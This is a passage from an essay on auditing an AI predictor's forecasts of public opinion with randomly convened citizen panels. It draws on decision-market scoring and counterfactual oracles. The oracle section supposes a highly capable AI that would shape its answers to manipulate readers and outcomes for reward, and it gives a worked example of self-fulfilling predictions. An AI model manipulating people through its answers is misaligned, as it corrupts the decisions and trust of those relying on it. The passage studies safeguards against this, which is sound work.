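Forecasts that are accurate on average over the list may still be inaccurate for the options that officials choose because of those forecasts. Suppose the ministry drafts 20 versions of the kidney proposal, varying the payment, the waiting period and who may donate, and adopts the one with the highest forecast support. Suppose also that exactly 50 per cent of people would support each version after deliberation, and that the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points.

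The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning version will therefore show support of about

50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59 per cent,

while a real panel would probably split down the middle. Drafting more versions makes this worse. With 100 of them the winner would show 63 per cent, and with 1,000 it would show 66, though none is any more popular than the rest.

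The ministry creates the overestimate by choosing the version with the largest error in its favor, so this can happen even if the predictor is unbiased. The predictor's errors on the 20 versions average about zero, so an audit of a few versions drawn at random would show no tendency to overestimate support.

A better predictor would have learned that the drafts hardly differ and would have put them all close to 50. In most real cases, some options do have more support than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true support also varied between versions with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's predicted support would average 63 per cent and its true support about 57, so about half of its apparent lead would be real. The ministry can't know this fraction without checking.

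The ministry therefore needs a second lottery, limited to the options it adopted because of their forecasts. A panel of 200 has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and averaging four such panels reduces this to less than 2, which is small enough to detect a shortfall of nine points. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest a related check for choosing research projects. They would fund the machine's recommended project and another picked at random, then score the machine on how much better its choice turned out. The ministry could likewise convene one panel on the winning draft and another on a random draft from the same 20. In the example, the two drafts would get about the same support, which would show the ministry that the predictor had not helped it choose.

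### Decision markets that sometimes act at random

So far the predictor has had no incentive to depart from the evidence. The Scientist AI is meant to work this way, since its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. But many predictors will come from companies that earn money from good scores, and some forecasters will be human. In 2011, Chen, Kash and colleagues worked out the conditions for keeping such forecasters honest when their forecasts also decide what gets tested, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*.

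In their example, a manager has to hire one of two developers, A or B. Two betting markets put the chance of finishing the project on time at 60 per cent if A is hired and 80 per cent if B is hired. Experts earn money by moving a price closer to the truth, but only the market for the developer who is hired pays out. One expert believes that the true chances are 70 and 80 per cent. If she only raises A's price to 70, the manager hires B and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's price below 70, the manager hires A and she is paid for correcting A's price. Because B never does the project, nobody finds out that she lied about B's chances.

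A ministry could create the same temptation by convening panels only on proposals with a forecast above 0.5. A company unsure about a difficult proposal could then forecast 0.4, knowing that no panel would contradict it.

The solution in the paper is to let chance decide some of the time and to divide each score by the probability of the action that the manager took. If the manager takes action a with probability d_a, and an honest scoring rule would give the forecast for that action a score of s_a, the expert's expected score is

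Σ d_a × (s_a / d_a) = Σ s_a.

The probabilities cancel out. The expert expects the same total as if the manager tested every action, so she gains nothing by steering the decision.

Chen and colleagues also prove that no scoring rule can strictly reward honesty unless every action has some chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an action that the manager will certainly not choose, nobody will ever test their disagreement, so no rule can make each of them strictly better off reporting her own belief than the other's.

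To get this honesty, the manager must sometimes hire the worse developer. The less often she does so, the larger the rewards she must be ready to pay, because she divides the score by a smaller probability. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who promises to hire at random is "simply not credible", since she will want the better developer when it is time to hire.

This objection is much weaker for an audit of panels. The ministry only has to choose at random which panels to convene, and can still adopt any policy it likes. Convening a panel on an unpromising proposal wastes some money but doesn't put a bad policy into effect. The bonuses use the same weights that made the average score unbiased. Each of the 400 questions has a 1 in 40 chance of getting a panel, so a bonus that would be C$1,000 if every panel met should be C$40,000 if the lottery picks that question. The ministry expects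 to pay the same total either way, but the company's income now depends heavily on luck. The theorems assume that forecasters don't mind this risk. They also cover only one forecast at a time, and an expert who trades repeatedly may still profit by misleading the others first.

Later papers propose ways to avoid the lottery. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts through proxy forecasts, so that the decision maker doesn't have to pick options that look worse. Chen, Ruberry and Shnayder describe a second method, in which a single expert recommends an action instead of forecasting the effects of every action. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that the decision rule can be deterministic, under certain conditions, if all the experts report at once without seeing one another's reports. Their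 uncertainty about the combined forecast then takes the place of the lottery. Sealed forecasts from several competing companies might meet those conditions, but the ministry would still need a real lottery for the average score to be unbiased.

### Oracles that score only when nobody reads the answer

A forecaster can also get a good score by changing the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke study this problem for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. As a worst case, they assume the oracle is extremely intelligent and would use its answers to manipulate people if that increased its reward.

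Their "counterfactual oracle" is rewarded only when nobody reads what it wrote. After the oracle answers, a chance event E, which they call an erasure, occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the true result F and scores the answer o against it. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing. Its reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score with its sign reversed. Answers that people read earn no reward, so manipulating readers is pointless. The best the oracle can do is state the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees its answer.

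*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes this in terms of cause and effect. The reward comes only from the world in which the answer goes unread, so nothing the answer does in the actual world can affect the reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the idea with 26 fictional companies whose profits depend partly on what the oracle predicts. If the prediction stays hidden, the companies earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If investors read it, each company earns 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of its predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 and is predicted to earn 6 therefore earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

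A small neural network trained only on the hidden answers learned to predict the hidden case almost perfectly. When people read its predictions, they were still too low, because the predictions raised profits. An oracle rewarded for accuracy in the read case could do better by predicting 10.5 for the same company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be perfectly accurate, but it would also have inflated the company's profit by three-quarters, from 6 to 10.5.

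The ministry's audit already works in much the same way. The predictor is scored only on the ten questions whose forecasts stayed sealed, not on the 390 whose forecasts officials read. In one respect the scheme suits panels better than companies. Investors want to know what a company will earn after everyone has read the forecast, whereas the ministry wants to know how people would vote after hearing the arguments but without seeing a predicted result. The sealed questions test that case.

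Armstrong and O'Rourke attach two conditions that an auditor could easily break. First, the test must take place whenever an answer is hidden. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone then tries it, and likewise the ministry must convene every panel the lottery picks, however embarrassing the subject. Second, nobody may put a hidden question to another oracle. If officials still waiting for the kidney panel buy and publish another company's forecast, the first predictor may predict this and forecast how people will vote after reading its competitor's forecast.

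*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the system uses for planning, so users always get an answer. But an outsider can't tell whether the system models that world correctly, so the ministry would still need sealed forecasts and real panels to find out. The paper also notes that people sometimes want a forecast to change the result, as when they ask about a future risk so they can prevent it.

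The other 390 forecasts can still influence a sealed panel, for instance if members take a published forecast about paying for blood plasma as a hint about kidneys. The ministry could measure the direct effect of a forecast by convening pairs of panels on the same question and telling one panel in each pair what the predictor expects. The difference between two panels of 200 has a standard error of about 5 points, so with one pair the ministry could detect only a large effect. Ten pairs would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points and cost C$15 million.

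### Beyond the reach of the draw

Some questions can't go to a panel even if the lottery picks them. The briefing might contain military secrets or a patient's records, or the decision might have to come within hours, as in the first days of an epidemic. Panels of future people and of animals are impossible too. If officials use forecasts on such questions anyway, the audit covers only the rest. Suppose that 60 of the 400 questions are of this kind, and that 30 clean audits of the other 340 put the upper bound on their error rate at 9.5 per cent. In the worst case, all 60 unchecked forecasts are wrong, and the error rate for the whole list could be as high as

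0.85 × 9.5 + 0.15 × 100 ≈ 23 per cent.

Further panels could bring this down to 15 per cent at best.

Rare errors are also easy to miss. If two of the 400 forecasts are disastrously wrong, 30 panels on questions drawn at random will miss both errors 86 per cent of the time, and 60 panels will miss both 72 per cent of the time. Drawing more heavily from the dangerous questions helps if the ministry can recognise them in advance. If both errors are among the 40 questions where a wrong answer could lead to deaths, 30 panels on questions drawn from those 40 would miss both only about 6 per cent of the time. Those panels would not catch a disastrous error outside that group. The Brier score would not make such an error stand out either, because it gives a wrong forecast about vaping the same weight as one about who gets a ventilator.

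The audit's results apply only to the version of the predictor that made the sealed forecasts and to the Canadian public as it was when the panels met. A new drug, a scandal or a change of government can make the predictor less accurate without anyone noticing, and a predictor trained on old panels may describe views the public no longer holds. To catch such changes, the ministry could spread its budget over time and convene one randomly chosen panel every month. If the error rate suddenly rose to 30 per cent, it would take 3.3 panels on average to find the first wrong verdict. There would still be a 12 per cent chance of finding none for six months, while officials went on acting on the other forecasts.
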